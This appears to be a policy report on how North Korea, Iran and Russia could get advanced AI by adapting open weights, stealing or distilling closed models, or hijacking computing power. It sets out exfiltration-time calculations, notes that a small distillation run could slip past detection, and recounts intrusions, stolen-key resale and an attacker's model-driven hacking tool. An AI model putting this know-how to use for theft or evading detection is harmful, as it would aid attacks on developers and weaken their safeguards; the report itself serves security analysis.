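These findings rest on one firm's reading of logs that outsiders cannot check, and the firm, Genians, sells a product that detects such attacks. Several pieces of evidence support the attribution, including methods seen in earlier Kimsuky campaigns and spellings that are normal in North Korea but not in the South. Still, the logs cover one group's servers, so they provide little evidence of what better-equipped parts of the North Korean state may be running.

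### National models built on foreign weights

Russian companies openly build on foreign models. Yandex and T-Bank, a large Russian bank under American and European sanctions, have both built on Qwen, and T-Bank has published several Russian-language versions of it. The Russian project Vikhr has built and published Russian-language versions of models from the American company Meta and the French company Mistral.

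Sber, by contrast, says it trained its 702-billion-weight GigaChat from scratch, but the model uses a memory-saving technique that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had published. Open releases often come with papers that explain how the developers built the models, and these papers can help even a company that never uses the weights.

**Iran.** The known Iranian examples are smaller and come from universities and private firms. Researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind in 2024 from the seven-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. They added 10,000 Persian tokens to its vocabulary, so that it would split Persian words into fewer pieces, and trained it on about two billion tokens of Persian text. By the usual rule of thumb, this training takes no more than about 60 H100-hours. In the same year, an Iranian company, Part, adapted the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 into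 a model called Dorna.

Meta's licences require users to obey trade law but evidently did not keep the weights out of Iran. It is unclear which models Iran's planned national platform will use. For North Korea, the only evidence is 38 North's judgement that the chatbot Fountain of Wisdom probably relies on a foreign open model.

Governments have good reason to keep quiet about building on foreign open weights, because a "national" model is less impressive if most of it came from Hangzhou or California. The published cases therefore probably understate how common the practice is. They also suggest that Russia and Iran rely on open weights for pretraining, the step they are least equipped to do themselves, and then adapt the models to their own languages, which takes fewer resources.

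### The hardware needed to run a model

Memory sets the minimum. All of a model's weights should fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it:

memory for weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers usually train with two bytes per weight. To run the model, they can round each weight to one byte or half a byte (four bits), usually with a modest loss of quality. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

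A model with eight billion weights, such as the one behind Dorna, takes up 4 gigabytes when each weight is stored in half a byte. In Llama 3's design, each token of text takes up another 128 kilobytes, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens adds about 1 gigabyte. The total of 5 gigabytes fits on the 8-gigabyte RTX 2070 that North Korean researchers probably used.

Small models are also better than their size suggests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

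The largest models need more hardware. *Kimi K2*, the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model, says the model has one trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, which requires thirteen H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so the owner needs two servers, and the three spare GPUs provide room for users' text. At half a byte per weight, the model fits in one server.

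Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which Moonshot AI trained for use at four bits each, according to the company's *Kimi K3*. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with more training, so it should need the same amount of memory.

| Model size | Bytes per weight | Memory for weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.5 | 4 GB | one gaming card with 8 GB |
| 32 billion | 0.5 | 16 GB | one gaming card with 24 GB |
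| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 16 H100s |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 GB | 8 H100s |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 24 H100s |

Twenty-four H100s draw about 38 kilowatts and cost about $1.2 million at Chinese black-market prices. At three times the world price, as in Iran, they cost nearly $2.2 million, or 2 per cent of the money the Iranian government had earmarked for AI. All three states can afford the chips, although Iran and North Korea would first have to find a supplier.

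A user who accepts slow output can run large open models without GPUs. Models such as Kimi K3 divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. SemiAnalysis notes that Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896. All of Kimi K3's weights must still be in memory, but the machine has to read only about 104 billion of them per token, which is possible, though slow, with ordinary server memory. In January 2025 the engineer Matthew Carrigan ran the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, on a $6,000 computer with no GPU, at six to eight tokens a second.

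Kimi K3 would need about twice the memory and might produce four or five tokens a second. At that speed, an answer that requires 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than half an hour. That could be fast enough for a weapons designer who asks one hard question a day, but not for a team of hackers.

### Serving many users

The same 24 H100s that hold Kimi K3.1 Pro for one person can serve many. Each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so at the efficiency of a good training run, the chips could process about 46,000 tokens a second, but writing answers is much less efficient than reading text. If they manage a tenth of that rate and each user gets 50 tokens a second, they can serve about 90 people at once.

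At any given moment, most employees are not waiting for an answer. If one in ten is, 24 chips are enough for a staff of 900, and a ministry of 10,000 needs about 270. At Iranian prices, those 270 cost around $24 million, a fifth of the earmarked money. A service for 100,000 officials would need 2,700 chips, about twice as many as all the earmarked money would buy. These estimates could be several times too high or too low, but the number of chips needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of users.

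An automated agent needs more computing capacity than a human user because it runs continuously. A thousand agents working at the same speed would need as many chips as the ministry of 10,000. A state would need fewer chips if it gave routine work to a smaller model. A model with 32 billion weights takes less than a third of the computation per token and fits on a single H100.

### Dependence on other people's releases

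None of the three states controls whether the next good model will be open. Chinese companies publish weights partly to win users and developers abroad, and they could stop if they found a better way to make money. Alibaba has already kept some of its largest Qwen models private. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability.

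Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model on a large scale. If open models owe part of their quality to closed ones, better protection of closed models could slow both the copying and the improvement of open ones.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing, American open models would be the main alternative. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December by Raschka's measure, so the lag would roughly double from three months to six. If all developers stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a year every year. Russia could still train new models of its own, though with a fraction of the compute. Iran and North Korea would be limited to the models they had already downloaded.

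The models they have already downloaded would keep working. A model that can translate intercepted messages, recognise a tank or write a convincing email in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030. The lag matters most in hacking, where defenders can use newer closed models to find and repair weaknesses first. Even there, an older model can be good enough if the defenders are slow. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited flaws for which the developers had published repairs that had not yet reached users.

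## Could a state steal or copy a closed model instead?

A state that steals a closed model's weights can use them as freely as those of a downloaded model, and it also gains whatever lead the closed model has over open ones. No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights, although Russia and North Korea probably have hackers who could. Copying a model by training on its answers is much cheaper. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, and several of those companies publish their models' weights. North Korea, Iran and Russia can therefore benefit from the copying without doing any themselves.

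### What one file is worth

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, points out that getting the one file that holds a closed model's weights is as good as having trained the model. At $3 a GPU-hour, the chip time for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million. A thief avoids that cost, as well as the cost of failed experiments, data and salaries.

A thief, like the user of a downloaded model, also escapes the developer's supervision. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could remove the safeguards built into the stolen weights.

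A model with a trillion weights fills 1 or 2 terabytes, depending on how precisely each weight is stored. Developers do not publish the size of their leading closed models, but Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the files at several terabytes. Toner runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. The time needed to move such a file is simple to work out:

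transfer time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

| File size | 10 megabits a second | 100 megabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 9 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 2 TB | 19 days | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 5 TB | 46 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes |

A good home connection runs at 100 megabits to 1 gigabit a second, and data centres have much faster links. Thieves have already stolen this much data from other victims. According to Toner, hackers took 4 terabytes in April 2026 from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took more than a terabyte from a technology provider.

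The size of a weights file does help a defender who limits how fast data can leave. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to do this for the systems that hold its weights. This works because a model's normal output is tiny compared with its weights. A cluster that writes 4,600 tokens a second, roughly what the previous section assumed for 24 H100s, sends out about 18 kilobytes of text a second. With the limit set at that rate, a 2-terabyte file would take more than three years to copy out.

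Such a limit protects only the copies behind it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own machines and laptops, though laboratories will probably keep them only in data centres in future. The best-known leaks did not involve breaking into a data centre. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online after the company had shared the weights with researchers. In 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model that the customer had received early.

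### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of the problem uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers into five groups by their resources, then described the security that would probably stop each group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
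| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

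Each budget covers a single operation. State services also bring tools, stolen access and legal protection they have built up over years, so their advantage over criminals is larger than the difference in budgets.

Level 5 would change how a laboratory works. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which builds on RAND's top level, cites American government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence and for enclosures that block radio emissions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some improvements could come quickly, but securing facilities and the hardware supply chain would probably take years.

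The leading laboratories are about halfway up the scale. In December 2026 two people told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both as below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

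The complaint about the exact score is fair, but Anthropic describes its own security in similar terms. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. It added that no other frontier developer could stop them either. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission is better evidence than anonymous remarks about an outside review.

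Google DeepMind has published less about its actual security. According to an older post by ailabwatch, a newsletter that follows AI labs' safety plans, DeepMind's framework recommended security from about level 2 to level 4 depending on what a model could do, with level 4 for models that could do AI research almost without humans. These were only recommendations, and ailabwatch found no details that would make them credible.

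### No confirmed theft, but several intrusions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no public report since then confirms one. This is only moderately reassuring, because a spy agency would not announce a theft, and a developer might not notice it or might keep quiet. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from The New York Times.

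Several incidents in 2026 exposed other information but not the weights. On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its weights. A microphone can capture a research idea, though not a weights file of several terabytes. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation may be enough to convey such an idea.

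The same month, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet, the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached weights, source code or conversations with its models. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, and Cathedral denied this.

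Business systems are usually separate from the machines that hold weights, so the intrusion doesn't show that a state could have reached the weights. But salary records and private messages would help a spy agency choose an employee to bribe or threaten.

In another case, contractors gained access to a closed model but did not take its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which was then among the company's strongest and closed to the public. The flaw stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what is probably the same incident and says that outsiders reached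 Mythos Preview on the day of its limited launch.

The laboratories are now spending more to guard against spies and insiders. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that people have sought jobs at the company under false identities. North Korean IT workers get jobs in the same way, but the filing does not identify the applicants.

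### What a stolen model loses

Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the developer's later improvements. Open models follow closely behind closed ones, so a thief who took the leading closed model would gain about three months over someone who waited for a comparable open model, or perhaps four to seven months in hacking ability. An unreleased model would give a longer lead, but fewer people have access to it and the developer probably guards it more closely.

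The file is also not a complete product. To run it, an engineer needs code that specifies how the weights fit together, which for a closed model is a trade secret. A thief who took that code too would still lack much of the software around the model, such as the tools that let an agent search files or test its own programs. RAND notes that developers' know-how is spread across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. The thief could try to steal this knowledge separately, and RAND's report describes 44 ways to do so.

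Hardware is another obstacle. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on its own TPU chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. The weights can be moved to other kinds of chip, but the software that makes them run fast may not work there. An experienced team at Yandex could rewrite it, perhaps in a few months, but the model's lead would shrink in the meantime. A thief with no suitable chips would have to get some or try to use the victim's.

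These losses matter less if the state wants a single ability that open models lack. A state that needs a model to find flaws in one piece of software can accept slow answers and clumsy tools. But for general office work or translation, it would take a large risk to get a model only slightly better than those it can download for free.

### Copying by mass questioning

Distillation does not require an intrusion. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor uses false accounts to distil their models.

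In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report described far larger campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before late February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | before late February 2026 |
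| MiniMax | over 13 million | before late February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about one exchange every 100 seconds, day and night, which no human customer would do. Anthropic says Alibaba mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its final answer, and used it to train three versions of Qwen.

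Some companies got their material indirectly. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers. One DeepSeek user was working with data from a Russian government agency linked to the defence ministry, and the user's questions exposed working passwords for a Russian government database to Anthropic, an American company.

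Other American developers report the same problem on a smaller scale. Lawfare notes that Google described one attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. In April 2026 the White House accused groups, most of them Chinese, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September three American security agencies issued an advisory saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

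There has been little public reply. Anthropic first accused Alibaba in a letter that Reuters saw in June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called the claims an attempt to hold back China's progress and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry.

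Tian is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the charge of using thousands of false accounts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls, so it also has an interest in making these accusations. Its evidence is still fairly specific. Anthropic says that account details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release. The exact counts are harder to check, because nobody outside the companies can see the records.

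### How much ability the copy inherits

Toner told the Senate that a developer cannot steal a whole model through distillation. Distillation produces training data, which lets the developer speed up or skip parts of its own work. The developer still needs a model to train, and it can download one with open weights.

Two public experiments from early 2025 give a rough idea of how much a model gains from training on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek trained existing open models on about 800,000 answers, most of them from its own reasoning model, R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, then solved 73 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 80 per cent for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47 per cent.

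A group led by Stanford researchers used much less material, training another 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's score in the same contest from 27 to 50 per cent. Mathematics suits distillation unusually well because the steps are written down and the answer is easy to check. A student model probably gains less of the teacher's factual knowledge, and less of its ability to carry out a long task in an unfamiliar computer system.

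Anthropic thinks the gains are broader than this. In its own research, distillation greatly improved coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. Anthropic also found that a distilled model could become more dangerous in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contained little about either. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how large these effects are. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

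All three states could afford to copy a model. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $50,000 at $25 per million tokens, the list price for answers from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Training a 70-billion-weight model on them would take about 600 GPU-hours, or three days on eight GPUs. Even a campaign the size of Alibaba's would cost roughly $7.6 million at the same rate, not counting charges for the questions or the cost of running the false accounts.

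Developers have made copying harder. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and can demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to be in China, Russia or Iran. Stronger safeguards led Zhipu to give up on extracting hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, but it then turned to a rival American company's model, which its staff thought had weaker protection. One developer's defences may therefore only shift copying to another developer's models.

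### Models as controlled goods

The US government's January 2025 control on closed weights, which it dropped in November 2026, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic went further in one respect, because it covered transfers to foreign nationals even inside the United States.

Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, noted that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It concluded that a licensing system now existed in practice, although a presidential order had disclaimed one.

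The episode shows that Washington will treat a model as it treats a chip or a missile part. The order changed little directly for the three states, because sanctions already blocked them from buying lawfully and a licence requirement does not stop theft. Such orders could still make theft harder if they lead developers to keep copies of the weights in fewer countries and give fewer people access. The nineteen days without the models also suggest how much such orders disrupt ordinary customers.

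Distillation is harder to address legally than theft, because the copier receives only the model's answers. The American developers treat it as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contract matter. The White House has promised to share information about distillation campaigns and help companies coordinate, but Lawfare found these measures underwhelming.

### Could North Korea, Iran or Russia do it?

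Russia has the strongest record of the kind of espionage that could reach a leading laboratory. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a group that the United States and Britain link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had read senior executives' email. The group later accessed some of Microsoft's source code. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator, consistent with the same group, who used Claude in attacks on more than 20 organisations and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the complete development software for a drone's vision system. Level 3 security is not meant to keep out attackers like Midnight Blizzard or this operator.

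North Korea has money and patience. Before the Bybit theft, its hackers broke into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, so they know how to reach a well-guarded target through a supplier. The $10 million budget that RAND assigns to a level 4 attack is 0.4 per cent of what TRM Labs thinks the Binance thieves still hold.

But North Korea's hackers have better-paid work. South Korea estimated in 2024 that the North had about 8,400 people in its hacking force. The $7.4 billion stolen in 2026 works out to about $880,000 each, so a hundred people who spent a year trying to break into a laboratory would forgo about $88 million. Such an operation would need the best hackers, who probably bring in far more than the average. In return, North Korea would get a model that it has few chips and few engineers to run.

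Iranian hackers have also handled large amounts of data. In 2017 American prosecutors charged an Iranian, Behzad Mesri, with hacking the television company HBO and trying to extort it over a claimed 1.5 terabytes of stolen data. A television company is a much easier target than a laboratory at level 3. Iran's state hackers rely heavily on deceptive emails and known software flaws, which makes them less likely to steal frontier weights, but they could still succeed because one careless employee may be enough.

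There is no public evidence that any of the three states has tried to steal a frontier model's weights, and Anthropic attributes all the distillation campaigns it has disclosed to companies in China. The three states have little need to run their own campaigns while those companies publish their weights. According to Anthropic, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking exercises from a leading American model before releasing GLM 5.3, the open model that built working attacks on Firefox. If that is right, a North Korean hacker can get some of the copied skill by downloading GLM 5.3 for free.

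A sanctioned state might still copy a closed model on a small scale, for example to improve a local model's Persian or its analysis of one kind of software. To spot distillation, Anthropic looks for huge volumes, repetitive questions and groups of linked accounts. The Stanford group needed a thousand exchanges, which would look like the normal use of one busy customer.

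## What can hijacked compute deliver in practice?

A state that has a model but too few chips could hijack someone else's machines. Intruders do this on a large scale, but almost always to mine cryptocurrency, resell access or run an existing model. There appears to be no public report of a state training a model on them. The known cases suggest that hijacking can supply a few GPUs for hours or days, enough to fine-tune a model or assist a team of hackers. No known case comes close to the scale that pretraining needs.

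### Clusters, cloud accounts and running models

Intruders can take computing power in three ways. They can break into a victim's existing cluster and run their programs alongside the owner's. They can take over a victim's cloud account and start new machines at the victim's expense, including GPU servers that the victim has never used. They can also use someone else's running model through a stolen key or a server left open to the internet. This last method gives them the model's answers but no control of the hardware, so they cannot train anything on it, although they could collect the answers for distillation.

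### ShadowRay 2.0

The best-documented seizure of AI clusters is a campaign that the security firm Oligo found in early November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how attackers took over machines running Ray, free software that spreads AI jobs across a cluster. Ray's developers designed it for closed networks, but many users leave its controls reachable from the internet. In March 2024, Oligo's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported a first campaign, in which other attackers had exploited this exposure for seven months. The second campaign may have begun in September 2024, about 14 months before Oligo found it.

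The attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency and looked especially for Nvidia A100 GPUs. They also stole database passwords, and used some machines to flood websites with traffic and others to find new victims. They gained access through one server to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Files like these could be worth more to a state than the computing power.

Lumelsky and Elbaz value the largest clusters at up to $4 million a year at cloud prices, or about $457 an hour. They price an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so even if A100s accounted for all the value, a cluster would have had only about 130 of them, equal to some 43 H100s. The true number was probably much lower. These clusters had a thousand or more machines, worth an average of less than 50 cents an hour each, and a server with an A100 costs far more than that. Most of the machines were probably ordinary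 servers with no GPU.

Forty-three H100s with fast links between them could fine-tune the 70-billion-weight model from earlier sections in under an hour, but would take nearly twelve years to pretrain it.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report a remote connection that stayed open for 22 hours, but they do not say how long the attackers usually held a machine. The campaign as a whole was hard to stop. GitLab, a code-hosting site that the attackers used to distribute their software, removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they had moved to its competitor GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

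One of the addresses the attackers used was at Cloudzy, the hosting company that Halcyon said was run from Tehran, and another was in Yandex's cloud in Moscow. Others were in São Paulo, Dublin and Seoul. Criminals rent or hijack servers wherever they can, so these addresses don't tie the campaign to Iran or Russia.

### How many machines the attackers held

The figure most often cited for ShadowRay 2.0, more than 200,000, is the number of Ray servers that anyone could reach over the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that attackers had compromised only some of these servers and that others were decoys. They don't give a total for hijacked machines, and neither does the security firm Wiz in its summary of the campaign.

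Estimates of how many servers the first campaign compromised varied widely. Oligo said attackers had compromised thousands. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 315 affected hosts on 28 March 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Anyscale addresses critical vulnerability on Ray framework but thousands were still exposed*. Even the smaller figure may include uncompromised machines, since Censys said most of the 315 showed an exposed login page.

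The number of machines hijacked in ShadowRay 2.0 is unknown. It was at least about a thousand, because Oligo saw one compromised cluster of that size, and may have been several thousand. The count of exposed servers doesn't narrow the range much, because one server can control a thousand machines or none. A separate mining campaign infected more than 3,400 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, so a total in the thousands would not be unusual.

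### New machines on the victim's bill

One intruder seems to have prepared to train a model but did not get far. On 28 November 2025, the intruder used leaked credentials to enter a company's Amazon cloud account and gained full control of it within eight minutes, probably with an AI model's help (Brucato and Clark, 2026, *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*).

The intruder first used nine AI models at the company's expense, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1. The intruder then tried five times to start a server with eight H100s, but failed because Amazon had none free. The intruder did start a server with eight A100s, which cost $32.77 an hour, but shut it down after five minutes. Five minutes on that server is equivalent to about a fifth of one H100-hour.

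The intruder had stored a script in the account that was meant to train a model, apparently one with 12 billion weights. The script tried to fetch the training code from a nonexistent address, which an AI model had probably made up. Brucato and Clark could not tell whether the intruder wanted to train a model or sell access to the server. Comments in Serbian hint at the intruder's origin, but nothing in their report points to a state.

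This case also shows that someone using a stolen account faces the same chip shortages as a paying customer. Cloud companies cap the number of GPUs each customer can start, and the cap is often zero for a customer who has never asked for any. The most useful accounts therefore belong to organisations that already do AI work, but these organisations are more likely to have someone watching their GPU use.

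Hijackers sometimes gain access to GPUs. In April 2026, an attacker used a leaked access token to start high-performance GPU machines at a victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE.

### Stolen keys

Intruders who only want a model's answers can steal access to a hosted model instead of hijacking computers. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody had stolen customers' keys to its hosted OpenAI models, TechTarget reports. The company sued ten unidentified people that December and in February 2025 named four defendants in the network, which it calls Storm-2139.

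According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected keys that customers had exposed in public sources, altered what the AI services would do and resold access. Many buyers made sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) says the defendants generated thousands of harmful images.

One of the four defendants appears to live in Iran, and the others in Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that the defendant in Iran had access to stolen keys and controlled the group's website and code. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and they do not include any link to the Iranian state. If they are right, somebody in Iran was using models that American companies do not offer there, without needing chips, a front company or a foreign bank account.

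Resale has since become a regular trade. The security firm Pillar put decoy AI servers on the internet and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traces part of this activity to a marketplace that sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price.

Other sellers are cheaper. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that discounts reach 97 per cent, according to Wallstreetcn's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* (2026). At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription costs $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account. A state's hackers can therefore buy access instead of stealing it themselves, and if they buy from one of these sellers, a ban does little more than make them wait for a new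 account.

### Unprotected model servers

Attackers can use some model servers without a stolen key. Ollama, one of the programs that Genians found on Kimsuky's servers, has no password by default, and many owners make it reachable from the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, counted 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. Fewer were open at any one time, and 36 per cent appeared only once. The security firm Cyera, cited by NewMaxx (2026), estimated that about 300,000 were open in May 2026.

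Most of these machines run small models. The most common size is 8 to 14 billion weights, usually stored at half a byte each. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 machines that were capable and dependable, with an average uptime of 87 per cent. If each generated 20 tokens a second with a model of 10 billion weights, the 5,000 together would do less than twice the computation of 24 H100s running Kimi K3. They could not pool their memory to run Kimi K3 themselves.

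A small model can still be useful to a hacker. In June 2026 the security firm Sysdig observed somebody using an unprotected Ollama server to drive an automated hacking tool. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that the tool prompted the model to identify a target's software, choose a weakness, plan the next step and search captured files for passwords. The first session lasted eight and a half hours. Two days later the same user ran three more sessions totalling about six and a half hours.

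The user connected from home internet lines in India and attacked only practice systems on private networks. Clark says the purpose is unclear and could be legitimate, although using the server without permission is not. The tool requested at least seven models, including three commercial ones that Ollama does not offer. The other four were open models, three of them with only 4 to 8 billion weights. The tool's developer had apparently switched from a paid service to a free one, which saves money when each attack requires hundreds of requests.

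### What intruders use the computing power for

Cryptocurrency mining is the most common recorded use of hijacked computers because it runs on almost any processor, does not need fast links between machines, loses almost nothing when interrupted and makes money immediately. Even intruders who reach AI systems often mine. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, reports that attackers took over gateways to Amazon's hosted models and used them for mining. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine.

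The clearest case of suspected state hackers running AI on hijacked machines involves China. Ticong's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (2026) reports that the hackers used their victims' computing power and reduced their exposure to outside monitoring. Google suspects UNC6508, a group it links to China. The group spies on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* notes that China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations.

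SiliconANGLE explains that running open-weight models this way hides the group's requests from commercial AI companies. Secrecy may therefore have mattered more to the group than saving money.

Hultquist says other state-backed groups and criminals also install models on companies' cloud servers, but Wallstreetcn's account does not name them. In all these cases, the hackers ran existing models.

Evidence about North Korea and Iran is thinner, and concerns cryptocurrency mining rather than AI. In 2017 North Korean hackers took over a South Korean company's server and mined about 70 Monero coins, worth around $25,000 at the time, according to South Korea's Financial Security Institute. In 2022 the US government's cybersecurity agency disclosed that hackers sponsored by the Iranian government had installed mining software in a federal agency's network. There seems to be no comparable public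 case for Russia.

A state that trained a model on hijacked machines would try to keep it secret. A fine-tuning job of a few hours could easily go unnoticed, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that small jobs haven't happened. It is stronger evidence against large ones, because the owners of thousands of GPUs would probably notice someone else using them for months.

### How long the machines last

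Nobody has published an average for how long intruders keep a hijacked GPU server. Whatever the figure is, a job that uses many machines will lose one of them much sooner:

average time between losses = average life of one machine ÷ number of machines

| Machines in the job | If each lasts 30 days on average | If each lasts 7 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 7 days |
| 8 | 3.8 days | 21 hours |
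| 100 | 7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 43 minutes | 10 minutes |

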